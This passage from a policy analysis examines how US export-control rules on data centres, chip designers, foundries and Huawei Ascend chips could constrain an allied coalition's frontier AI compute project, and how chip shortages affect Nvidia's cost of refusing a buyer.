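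The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work and data as if they were one. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two towns. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight gives the example of a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

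BIS also requires chip sellers to get information on how a data centre buying their chips checks the customers who use its machines, including whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. This goes further on ownership than the Entity List currently does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the separate rule on companies at least half owned by listed entities suspended until 10 January 2027.

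The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that an online shop uses to suggest products or a social network uses to rank posts. A Chinese retailer can rent unlimited computing power for this purpose if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and software that generates new content does not qualify.

### What happens to chips already installed

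This control can also apply to chips that stay where they are, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. For example, a Malaysian data centre that has served only local banks needs a licence to start supplying Chinese customers above the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that this is true even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. According to National Law Review, sellers that ship chips without a licence must now warn the recipient about this requirement.

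BIS dealt separately with data centres that were already serving Chinese customers in November, because they had not changed anything. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. Because the stated penalty concerns future chips, an operator that never expected to buy another American chip could ignore the deadline and keep its machines running, though BIS might then put it on the Entity List.

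### Applying the same design to an ally

Section 744.24 covers only customers from Macau and the D:5 countries, so a laboratory in an allied country such as France can own or rent 3 million chips under it without a licence. But on the broad reading that Holland & Knight describes, if the laboratory sold its models to Chinese companies, the data centre it rents from might become subject to the rule.

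If BIS ever replaced the D:5 countries with the coalition's members, the project would be at 9,000 times the threshold, because 3 million B200s at 36,000 TPP each have an aggregate TPP of 108 billion. To stay under the threshold, the project would have to divide its chips among more than 9,000 unconnected sites. The chips would then be useless for training a single large model, which requires them to exchange results constantly. BIS could even raise the threshold a hundredfold, to the equivalent of about 33,000 B200s, which would exempt nearly every European bank, hospital and university but still leave the project at 90 times the limit.

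It is harder to say how such a rule would affect the 1.5 million chips already in place. If the project had been using them to train frontier models before the rule appeared, continuing to do so would not be a change of use. BIS could try to call each new training run a new use, which seems a strained reading, or it could set a deadline like the one for data centres with Chinese customers. In either case, the chips would be in France, under French law and probably under guard, and BIS could not seize them.

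The United States would have to threaten the coalition with other losses. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for advanced chips or lowering their standing in the export control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily cut off their supplies. These threats are serious for a country that still wants American chips or customers, but none would stop a machine already running.

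Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, lost access to new Nvidia chips but apparently kept renting out those it already had. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspect that some of them went to China, which Megaspeed denies. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month. New supplies therefore stopped within weeks of the request, without an Entity Listing. But in November 2026, about two years into the investigation, The Korea Times still described Megaspeed as supplying computing power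 to Chinese companies. The case isn't a clean test of control over delivered chips, since BIS had not clearly forbidden such rentals before that month.

### The five added countries

Because BIS feared diversion, the same rule also required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even for transfers within each country. The exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or parent depends on monthly reports to BIS. According to National Law Review, these reports include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS therefore gets a regular record of where American companies keep their chips in these countries, even though it issues no licences for those chips.

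This exemption does not cover section 744.24, so even an American-owned data centre in Malaysia needs a licence for chips meant to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

Friendly relations with Washington did not keep a country off the list. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore is a close security partner. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore was still working out what the rule would mean for it after BIS released the text. According to The Tech Portal, an earlier press report had also named Norway and South Africa, but neither was on the final list. If that report was accurate, someone in Washington had considered requiring licences for Norway, a NATO member. The concern would presumably still have been diversion to China, so this is weak evidence about how officials would treat a rival AI project, but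 it does suggest that an alliance alone would not guarantee lenient treatment.

### Renting instead of buying

A coalition that could no longer buy chips would want to rent far more computing power than Leicht budgets for, and the risk would depend on whom it rented from.

The largest cloud companies are American. If Amazon or Microsoft rented chips in Virginia to the project, section 744.24 would offer no model for stopping them, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported, according to The National Law Review. The President could instead use emergency powers under IEEPA. The Commerce Department relied on that law in January 2024 when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. Officials might not need any formal power, since these companies hold large government contracts and would probably listen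 to a request. A company that agreed could close the project's account the same day, leaving the project with no hardware to fall back on.

A European cloud company would be only slightly safer. BIS could threaten to withhold new chips from the company unless it dropped the project as a customer. Governments that had staked $500 billion on frontier AI might withstand that threat for a while, but it would be much harder for a cloud company with thousands of other customers who all expect the latest hardware. The coalition could reduce the risk by buying the company or its data centres, so that it owned the chips instead of renting them. But if BIS already required licences for the country concerned, the purchase might need one too, because a change of ownership is also an in-country transfer.

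### The dispute over authority

BIS's authority to regulate rented computing power is uncertain. It earlier advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", its export regulations. BIS reasoned that a cloud company keeps its chips and sends the customer only the results, so it does not ship the customer any controlled goods, software or technology.

Some members of Congress thought closing this gap required a new law. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that controls on physical exports did not cover it. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

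BIS had pressed for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the extra authority. The November rule therefore looks like a change of mind, though perhaps not by BIS, because the Treasury and the National Security Council helped write it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS.

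The legal basis is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. When Nvidia ships a chip, BIS clearly has power over the shipment, and it can refuse a licence because of what the buyer will do with the chip. Its power over a change of use after delivery is less obvious, but its definition of a transfer has long included such changes. The legal basis is weakest for requiring data centres to get licences to continue a service they already provide. The chips stay where they are and their use doesn't change, so BIS seems to be regulating the service itself, which it used to say it could not do.

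BIS has also reinterpreted a rule from October 2023, which requires licences for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It now says that the rule always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". This is worrying for an allied project, because BIS may later treat an arrangement as unlawful even if it seemed lawful when the chips arrived.

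If a court rejected parts of the November rule, BIS could get some of the same control through licence conditions, as it already does for China. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made certain chip exports conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Nobody disputes that BIS can attach conditions to a licence. But it would have to require licences for France before it could use this method on French data centres, and the conditions would apply only to chips shipped afterwards. The Remote Access Security Act might not help against France either, because Congress has described the bill as a way to restrict access by foreign adversaries, and a French laboratory would say that it is not one.

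### Could the United States disable the chips?

There is no public evidence that anyone in Washington can turn the chips off. If someone could, the legal position would matter less. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors, after Chinese regulators questioned it about them. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they receive a new digital licence at regular intervals, but no AI chip now on sale is known to work like this.

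Checking where a chip is would be easier. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several places narrows the area. In late 2025 Nvidia was developing software of this kind that customers could choose to install.

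The proposed Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Senators were still considering proposals on chip tracking in November 2026, according to The Korea Times. The Tech Portal mentions reports that the government has already hidden trackers in some shipments, but these trackers show only where the equipment goes. Location checks would add little for an allied project, because BIS would already know that its chips were in Marseille. They would mainly help BIS notice if friendly companies elsewhere were quietly passing chips on to the project.

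Nvidia's continuing support already gives the US government some influence over delivered chips. The chips run built-in software, called firmware, and accept only versions digitally signed by Nvidia, so the project could not replace it with its own. If Nvidia withdrew its support, the existing firmware would keep working, but the project would miss security fixes and speed improvements, and its engineers would have to solve problems they would normally pass to Nvidia. BIS could require licences for the updates, since section 744.24 already covers software associated with the chips. Its regulations also forbid anyone to service an item they know is involved in a violation, so Nvidia's engineers could not service the chips if BIS declared the project's training unlawful.

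Spare parts would run short more gradually. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would have a fault in a year, or roughly 135,000 in a fleet of 1.5 million. Many would work again after a restart or repair, so permanent losses would be smaller. The project could prepare by storing spares, but it could not store chips that Nvidia had yet to design. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so the project would fall behind the American laboratories long before its own chips wore out.

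## Where the chips come from and where US law takes hold

Leicht's second premise, that the supply chain runs entirely through an American firm, is nearly true of AI chip design and sales but not of manufacturing. Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips with Dutch machines and joins them to Korean memory. US law governs Nvidia directly and reaches the foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. Washington also relies on those companies' governments to run similar controls.

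### One chip from design to delivery

The table follows a Blackwell chip through its main stages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published the estimate for chip design in January 2026. Foxconn estimated its own share, and the other shares come from market-research firms: TrendForce for design software and fabrication, Counterpoint for memory, and IDC for networking. The software figures are for 2024 and most of the others are for mid-2025, so the exact percentages will have changed.

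| Stage | Leading firms | Where they are | How US law reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys 31%, Cadence 30%, Siemens EDA 13% | United States (Siemens EDA has a German parent) | Directly |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of the world's AI computing power | United States | Directly |
| Fabrication | TSMC, 70% of contract chipmaking revenue | Taiwan | Foreign direct product rule |
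| Lithography | ASML, all of the most advanced machines | Netherlands | Mainly through Dutch export controls |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | South Korea (Micron is American) | Foreign direct product rule; Micron directly |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most of the capacity for AI chips | Taiwan | Foreign direct product rule |
| Servers | Foxconn, about 40% of AI servers | Taiwan, with factories in several countries | Through the chips inside |
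| Networking | Nvidia, about 26% of data-centre Ethernet switch sales | United States, with design teams in Israel | Directly |

BIS has already restricted exports of design software. In May 2025 it wrote to the three leading suppliers that they needed licences to supply China, and it withdrew the letters about five weeks later during trade talks. Customers usually rent this software for a fixed period and unlock it with digital keys, so a European design team that lost its supplier could use it only until its keys expired.

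Nvidia sends its finished chip designs to TSMC, a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC's chips fall under US jurisdiction because they are made with American machines, from firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In its January 2025 rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) judged it "extremely challenging" to exceed the rule's performance thresholds without American technology, software and tools. The rule also spelled out BIS's power to notify a company that particular foreign-made goods fall under US jurisdiction, and which licence requirements apply. BIS could therefore write to TSMC as well as to Nvidia, though TSMC could raise the same objection as Nvidia.

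Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, after American pressure. US law could cover them too. Under rules that BIS issued in December 2024, a chipmaking machine built abroad can fall under US jurisdiction if it contains a single American-origin chip, and sellers must presume that it does. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that this covers virtually every such machine in the world. But the rules restrict only sales to China, other arms-embargoed countries and certain listed factories. BIS also exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which run their own controls, but not exports from South Korea.

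None of this would stop ASML from supplying a chip factory in France. The factory would still need American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of each chip, and it would take years to build. TSMC's plant in Dresden, due to start production in 2027, will make chips no finer than 12 nanometres, several generations behind the process used for Blackwell.

SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory in South Korea. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to this memory, including memory made abroad, but again only for sales to China and other embargoed countries, so a French chip designer can buy it without a licence. The November 2026 rule on data centres leaves out memory sold separately, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a similar rule aimed at an ally would not cut off this supply. BIS would have to write a further rule, and South Korea, which hosts American troops and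 is home to the main sellers, might well object.

TSMC mounts the processor and its memory on a thin piece of silicon that connects them. Companies such as Foxconn then build the finished modules into servers. The chips remain under US jurisdiction throughout, but BIS has kept an exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, that lets companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips for development, production or storage. A Malaysian factory can therefore keep assembling servers that a Malaysian data centre now needs a licence to buy. To make thousands of these servers work as one machine, the buyer also needs fast switches and cables. Nvidia got much of its networking technology by buying Mellanox, an Israeli company, in 2020, and Broadcom, the main alternative supplier of switch chips, is American.

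Leicht's premise is good enough for Nvidia's own chips, because Nvidia decides who gets the finished chips wherever TSMC made them, and BIS can give orders to Nvidia. The foreign production stages matter more if the coalition looks for a chip that no American company sells, because Washington would depend on a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea to refuse the order.

Recent evidence suggests that TSMC would comply with US controls. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026), published a day after the November rule took effect, reports that the company was about to halt some Chinese orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers got American licences. That leaves Chinese designers mostly with the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The article relies on unnamed sources, and TSMC said only that it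 would comply with the rules where they apply. It has a strong commercial reason to do so, since about three-quarters of its revenue comes from customers in North America. But Taiwan also sees China as a threat, and it doesn't see France or Canada that way, so TSMC might be less willing to cut off a French or Canadian project.

### Chips from other American companies

A coalition that could not buy Blackwells would need to get the same computing power another way. The next table shows how many of each alternative would match the combined TPP of 3 million B200s. It uses the makers' advertised speeds, except for Huawei's Ascend 910C, whose speed is an outside estimate.

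| Chip | Designer's country | TPP | Number needed to match 3 million B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | United States | about 36,900 | 2.9 million |
| AMD MI325X | United States | 20,919 | 5.2 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | United States | about 10,400 | 10.4 million |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | South Korea | about 16,000 | 6.8 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | China | about 12,500 | 8.7 million |
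| Nvidia H100 (2022) | United States | 15,832 | 6.8 million |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | United States | 4,992 | 21.6 million |

TPP overstates what the weaker chips can do in a large training run, because it leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging results, and a cluster with two or three times as many chips has more results to exchange. Engineers would also have to rewrite software they had built for Nvidia chips.

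AMD and Google are the only alternatives with both the performance and the volume. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips over several years, about as much as Leicht's whole project, and Anthropic agreed that month to use up to a million Google TPUs. Google and Amazon have mostly rented out their chips instead of selling them, so using those chips would leave the coalition dependent on an American cloud company.

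AMD, Google and Amazon are all based in the United States and have TSMC make their chips, and every American chip in the table falls under 3A090.a. BIS could therefore send AMD and Google the same letter as Nvidia on the same day. Buying from several American companies would protect the coalition against Nvidia's prices and delays, but not against US export controls.

### Chips designed in Europe, Japan or South Korea

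Several companies outside the United States and China design AI chips, but mostly for running models rather than training them. They include VSORA in France, Axelera in the Netherlands and Preferred Networks in Japan. None is known to have supplied the chips for a frontier training run. The British company Graphcore hoped to compete with Nvidia in training and raised about $700 million, but Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than it had raised.

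South Korea comes closest to having its own supply chain. Rebellions, a South Korean company, designs the Rebel-Quad, and Samsung makes the chip and supplies its memory. On paper, the chip is about as fast as an H100. But Samsung's factories, like TSMC's, use American machines and software, so the foreign direct product rule covers chips from both. Samsung had only about 7 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. South Korea also might not join the project. Japan's new foundry, Rapidus, plans to start mass production in 2027 with a process based on IBM's technology.

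A new training chip usually takes two or three years to design, and more time to produce in quantity. A coalition that started in 2027 might have a useful number of them by about 2030, roughly when Leicht's four-year project would be ending. A home-designed chip could therefore support a later generation of models but would arrive too late for the first. It would also be subject to a control that doesn't apply to buyers of Nvidia chips.

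### Who may order an advanced chip

A foundry may not know what the chips it makes can do. BIS explained in January 2025 that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design, and that a customer can have several modest dies (pieces of silicon) packaged elsewhere into one powerful chip. TSMC ran into this problem in 2024, when a die it appeared to have made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned up inside a Huawei Ascend processor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million such dies for Huawei through other companies.

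BIS responded by telling foundries and packaging companies to assume the worst. If a logic chip uses a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, they must presume that it is a 3A090.a chip for a data centre. BIS chose the process as its test because a foundry can check it immediately, without trusting the customer. Under the January 2025 rule a foundry could overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

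- The designer is "approved", which means that BIS has vetted it and put it on a public list, or "authorized", which means that it is based in a suitable country and agrees to regular reporting.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip.
- A packaging company on another BIS list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

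To count the transistors, the foundry uses an approximation:

transistor count = transistors per square millimetre for that process × area of the die in square millimetres

The packaged chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors in total. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A 5-nanometre-class process fits about 140 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a chip reaches 30 billion at roughly 214 square millimetres. Phone processors usually fall below the transistor limit, but a B200, with 208 billion, is far above it, as is any chip that could compete with it. A company designing a training chip therefore has to be approved or authorized.

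BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. The list also had three companies based in continental Europe (Infineon, NXP and Nokia), but none sells chips for training large models. Other European designers can be authorized instead, on condition that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter what it has sold them and how much.

This status is temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the cut-off from April to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). After that date a designer stays authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. If BIS keeps to this timetable, a French start-up that applies on the last day will lose its status on 29 June 2027 unless BIS has approved it by then. A committee of several departments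 decides, considering among other things the applicant's relationships with American and foreign companies and its home country's export controls. BIS can later suspend or revoke an approval.

Until November 2026, losing this status would have mattered less to a French designer. The presumption determined how a foundry had to classify a chip, but the accompanying worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The November rule introduced the licence requirement for chips from designers with neither status, as National Law Review explains. From the middle of 2027, a French company that had failed to win approval would need a US licence to have its own chips shipped from Taiwan to Paris.

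Under the current rules, the United States could block a European AI chip more easily than it could block a sale of Nvidia chips to the same European buyer. The committee could turn down the designer's application, or leave it unanswered for 180 days, without a new rule, a letter or an Entity Listing. BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from hiding behind foreign designers, and nothing suggests that it plans to use the rule this way. It has already postponed the deadline once, partly to give itself more time to process applications. The coalition might get round the problem by having Infineon or NXP take over the design. BIS could revoke their approval too, but that would disrupt the supply of chips to carmakers and other industries, including American ones.

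Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so each company needs approval straight away. Without it, TSMC must get a licence for each shipment of the company's advanced AI chips, even to customers in the United States' closest allies. Nvidia's large Israeli design teams should be unaffected because Nvidia is on the approved list.

The November rule also closed the two transistor-counting routes to designers that are based, or have parent companies, in certain countries, including China and the five that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to its licence list. A Malaysian company that designs a small 16-nanometre chip for televisions must now be approved, because it can't be authorized and the foundry can no longer clear the chip by counting transistors. It is less clear whether the change applies to Israel. National Law Review says it covers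 Country Group D:4, which includes Israel. BIS describes it as covering countries that need a licence for advanced chips, a requirement from which it has generally exempted Israel.

Foundries seem to have reacted cautiously. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* repeats a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held back some shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), TSMC had not confirmed this, and nobody had said how many shipments were held or for how long. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes fears that losing the packaging route would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. If these reports are right, uncertainty alone can delay chips for companies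 that BIS never meant to stop. It would probably also delay a coalition's chip if TSMC thought the US government disliked the project.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The best-known AI chips from outside the American supply chain are Huawei's Ascend series, which China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes without ASML's most advanced machines. Huawei cannot make enough of them. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Later press reports said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. If it met that target and sold all of them to the coalition, they would provide about 7 per cent of the computing power in Leicht's plan. Chinese AI companies want the same chips and would get them first.

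American law also makes these chips risky to use, even in France. On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on General Prohibition 10, a rule that forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS reasons that the Ascend's makers probably used American design software or manufacturing equipment based on American technology, which would bring the chip under US jurisdiction. Because Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, the makers would have needed an American licence, and BIS assumes that they did not have one. If BIS is right, making the chip violated American law.

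The guidance matters mainly because it makes it harder for users to claim they didn't know of a violation. A French buyer might once have claimed not to know how Huawei got its chips made. BIS has now told everyone, naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and has warned that users risk fines, prison and the loss of access to American exports. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but softened this to a warning about the risk after China protested. The softer version is easier to defend, since BIS would still have to prove in each case that a violation had occurred and that the user knew of it.

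A week after the guidance appeared, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within about a day. It did not cite the guidance as the reason, but the case suggests even a small, public order of Huawei chips is awkward for a country that also wants to buy from Nvidia.

The threat would be weaker against a coalition that had already lost its supply of American chips. An American prosecutor could not easily reach French officials who ran Ascend chips in a state data centre. Banks, shipping companies and software firms would be much more exposed, because they need access to the American market, and General Prohibition 10 also covers financing, transporting and servicing the chips. The coalition would also depend on Beijing instead of Washington, and Beijing controls its own technology exports.

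### Smuggled and second-hand chips

Chinese buyers have got round American controls by smuggling chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Its best guess was 140,000, which is less than 5 per cent of the number in Leicht's plan. Tom's Hardware repeats a claim by unnamed sources that smugglers have moved 1.5 million Nvidia chips in all. If this were true, smuggled chips could supply half the project. But the figure is hard to believe without better evidence, because at a typical price of about $30,000 a chip it would mean $45 billion of hardware.

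If Washington began requiring licences for France, smuggling would mostly involve ordinary European companies buying chips lawfully and quietly passing them on to the project, which would itself require a licence. Small numbers of chips might go unnoticed, but a campus drawing five gigawatts is easy to see from space, and BIS would ask where its chips had come from. Nvidia could then stop supplying the companies that had passed them on.

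Export controls still apply to chips bought second-hand rather than from the manufacturer. Chips do not lose their classification with age, and even an A100 from 2020 has a TPP just above the 3A090.a threshold. There are also too few second-hand chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips in the world had the computing power of a little over 15 million H100s. Leicht's project would need the equivalent of 6.8 million, nearly half of that total, and their owners were mostly American companies that were still using them.

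Older chips also need much more electricity for the same work. Three million B200s draw about 3 gigawatts at 1,000 watts each. The 6.8 million H100s needed to match them would draw about 4.8 gigawatts at their maximum of 700 watts each, and the equivalent number of A100s would draw 8.6 gigawatts. These figures exclude cooling, networking and the rest of the server. A few hundred thousand second-hand H100s would still be useful for experiments and for serving customers, and the coalition could buy them now, while nobody needs a licence to send them to France.

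## Why a chip shortage lowers the cost of refusing a buyer

Leicht also thinks chip controls are easy because there are enough American buyers for any chips the coalition does not get. A seller that can supply other customers has less reason to lobby Washington against an export ban. Nvidia was in that position at the end of 2026. But the coalition would be buying until about 2030, and the shortage may not last that long.

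### When a refusal costs no sales

Suppose Nvidia can make K chips a year, and all its customers together want D chips at the current price. One of them wants q. If the US government forbids that sale, the others still want D − q, and Nvidia sells everything it makes as long as

D − q ≥ K

If the others want fewer than K, Nvidia loses K − (D − q) sales, up to a maximum of q.

For example, say Nvidia can make 100 chips and the refused customer wanted 20. If total demand was 130, the others want 110, and Nvidia still sells all 100. If total demand was 110, the others want 90, and Nvidia loses 10 sales. If total demand was 100 or less, Nvidia loses all 20 sales.

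If Nvidia learns of a refusal early enough not to make the chip, it loses only its gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so at that margin it would lose about $30,000 on a chip priced at $40,000. If Nvidia has already made the chip and can't sell it to anyone else, it loses the full $40,000.

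Leicht estimates that chips and data centres would cost $275 billion to $300 billion over four years but does not say how much of that is for chips. If 60 per cent went to Nvidia, which is probably a generous assumption, Nvidia would receive $41 billion to $45 billion a year. Its data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the October quarter, or about $430 billion at an annual rate, so the project would account for about 10 per cent of them. The 60 per cent share works out at $55,000 to $60,000 a chip, which would have to include much of the server and networking equipment. If the project paid $30,000 a chip and bought nothing else from Nvidia, it would account for only about 5 per cent of sales.

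The table uses the higher estimate, with an order of $43 billion a year and supply of $430 billion.

| Total demand compared with supply | Demand left after refusal, $ billion | Lost sales, $ billion a year | Lost gross profit, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% above | 473 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% above | 409 | 22 | 16 |
| Equal | 387 | 43 | 32 |

So refusing the project's order costs Nvidia nothing if demand exceeds supply by at least 10 per cent. The order would also matter less as Nvidia grew. Nvidia expects its revenue to rise by about 75 per cent in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, which would reduce the order to about 6 per cent of its data-centre sales.

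The calculation assumes a fixed price, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. If Nvidia raised its prices until no customers were waiting, losing the coalition would force it to cut prices to sell the same number of chips. If a 10 per cent price cut raises the number of chips customers want by about 10 per cent, Nvidia would have to cut all its prices by roughly 10 per cent and would lose about $43 billion a year. That is as much as the order was worth, and Nvidia would save nothing on production.

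Nvidia doesn't currently set its prices this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia has absorbed rising component costs to keep the prices it had agreed with customers. But it plans new prices for the coming fiscal year, and the closer they get to what customers would be willing to pay, the more a refusal would cost.

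### How short chips are

Most of the direct evidence comes from Nvidia. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its new rule, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at that time also its interim chief executive, responded by telling analysts that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong" (NDTV Profit, *'Momentum Is Real'*). Her argument is the same as Leicht's, but she was speaking for the seller. She repeated the point on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). But she was reassuring investors on both occasions, and she did not quantify the gap between demand and supply in either statement.

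Nvidia's purchases are better evidence, because it would lose a lot of money if it misjudged demand. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion over two quarters. Tom's Hardware reports that long-term memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Nvidia has also had to pay for more packaging capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. It also reports that Kinsus, which makes the layered boards that chips sit on, will expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. These purchases suggest that memory and packaging now limit how many chips Nvidia can deliver, though the purchases should also help end the shortage.

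The rental market also suggests that chips are scarce. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from xAI, a competitor. Renting can be quicker than building, but a laboratory that could get enough chips of its own would probably not pay a rival $15 billion a year.

Nvidia's loss of most of its Chinese business is close to a test of this argument. China accounted for about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, a slightly larger share than the coalition would have. For the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia expects about $130 billion of revenue, more than in any previous quarter, even though it assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. It might have earned even more with those sales, but growth elsewhere has more than offset their loss.

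Other customers may not be able to take the coalition's chips immediately. Kress told analysts that land, power and buildings also limit how fast customers can expand, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. A cloud company that wants another 100,000 chips but has no electricity for them is a poor replacement buyer this quarter. The coalition, by contrast, would bring 5 to 6 gigawatts of new sites.

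### Supply conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS made the American chip supply part of its licensing policy in January 2026, when it opened some sales to China to case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and AMD's MI325X meet both limits.

To get case-by-case review, the seller has to give BIS assurances about supply, with data to support them:

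- The exports will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of the seller's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- Making chips for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- The total processing performance of the chips sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 per cent of what the seller has shipped to American customers in the same model.

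Without these assurances, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the presumption of denial. Each shipment must also have a sample tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

Because the third condition compares chips of the same model, it effectively limits the number of chips. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers since the model went on sale, it can send up to 500,000 to China. The limit rises only when American customers buy more H200s, so it would stop rising once they all switched to newer chips.

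Nvidia could meet the first condition even during a shortage, because the condition allows for normal lead times, which BIS does not define. If every customer waits nine months, Nvidia can argue that nine months is normal and that sales to China have delayed nobody. Without this allowance, the condition would look almost impossible to meet, because Nvidia would have to certify that American supplies are sufficient while telling investors that demand exceeds supply.

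The conditions did not stop BIS from approving sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If all of them were H200s, they would have about 13 per cent of the computing power in Leicht's plan. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China, so nobody found out whether the exports would have delayed American orders.

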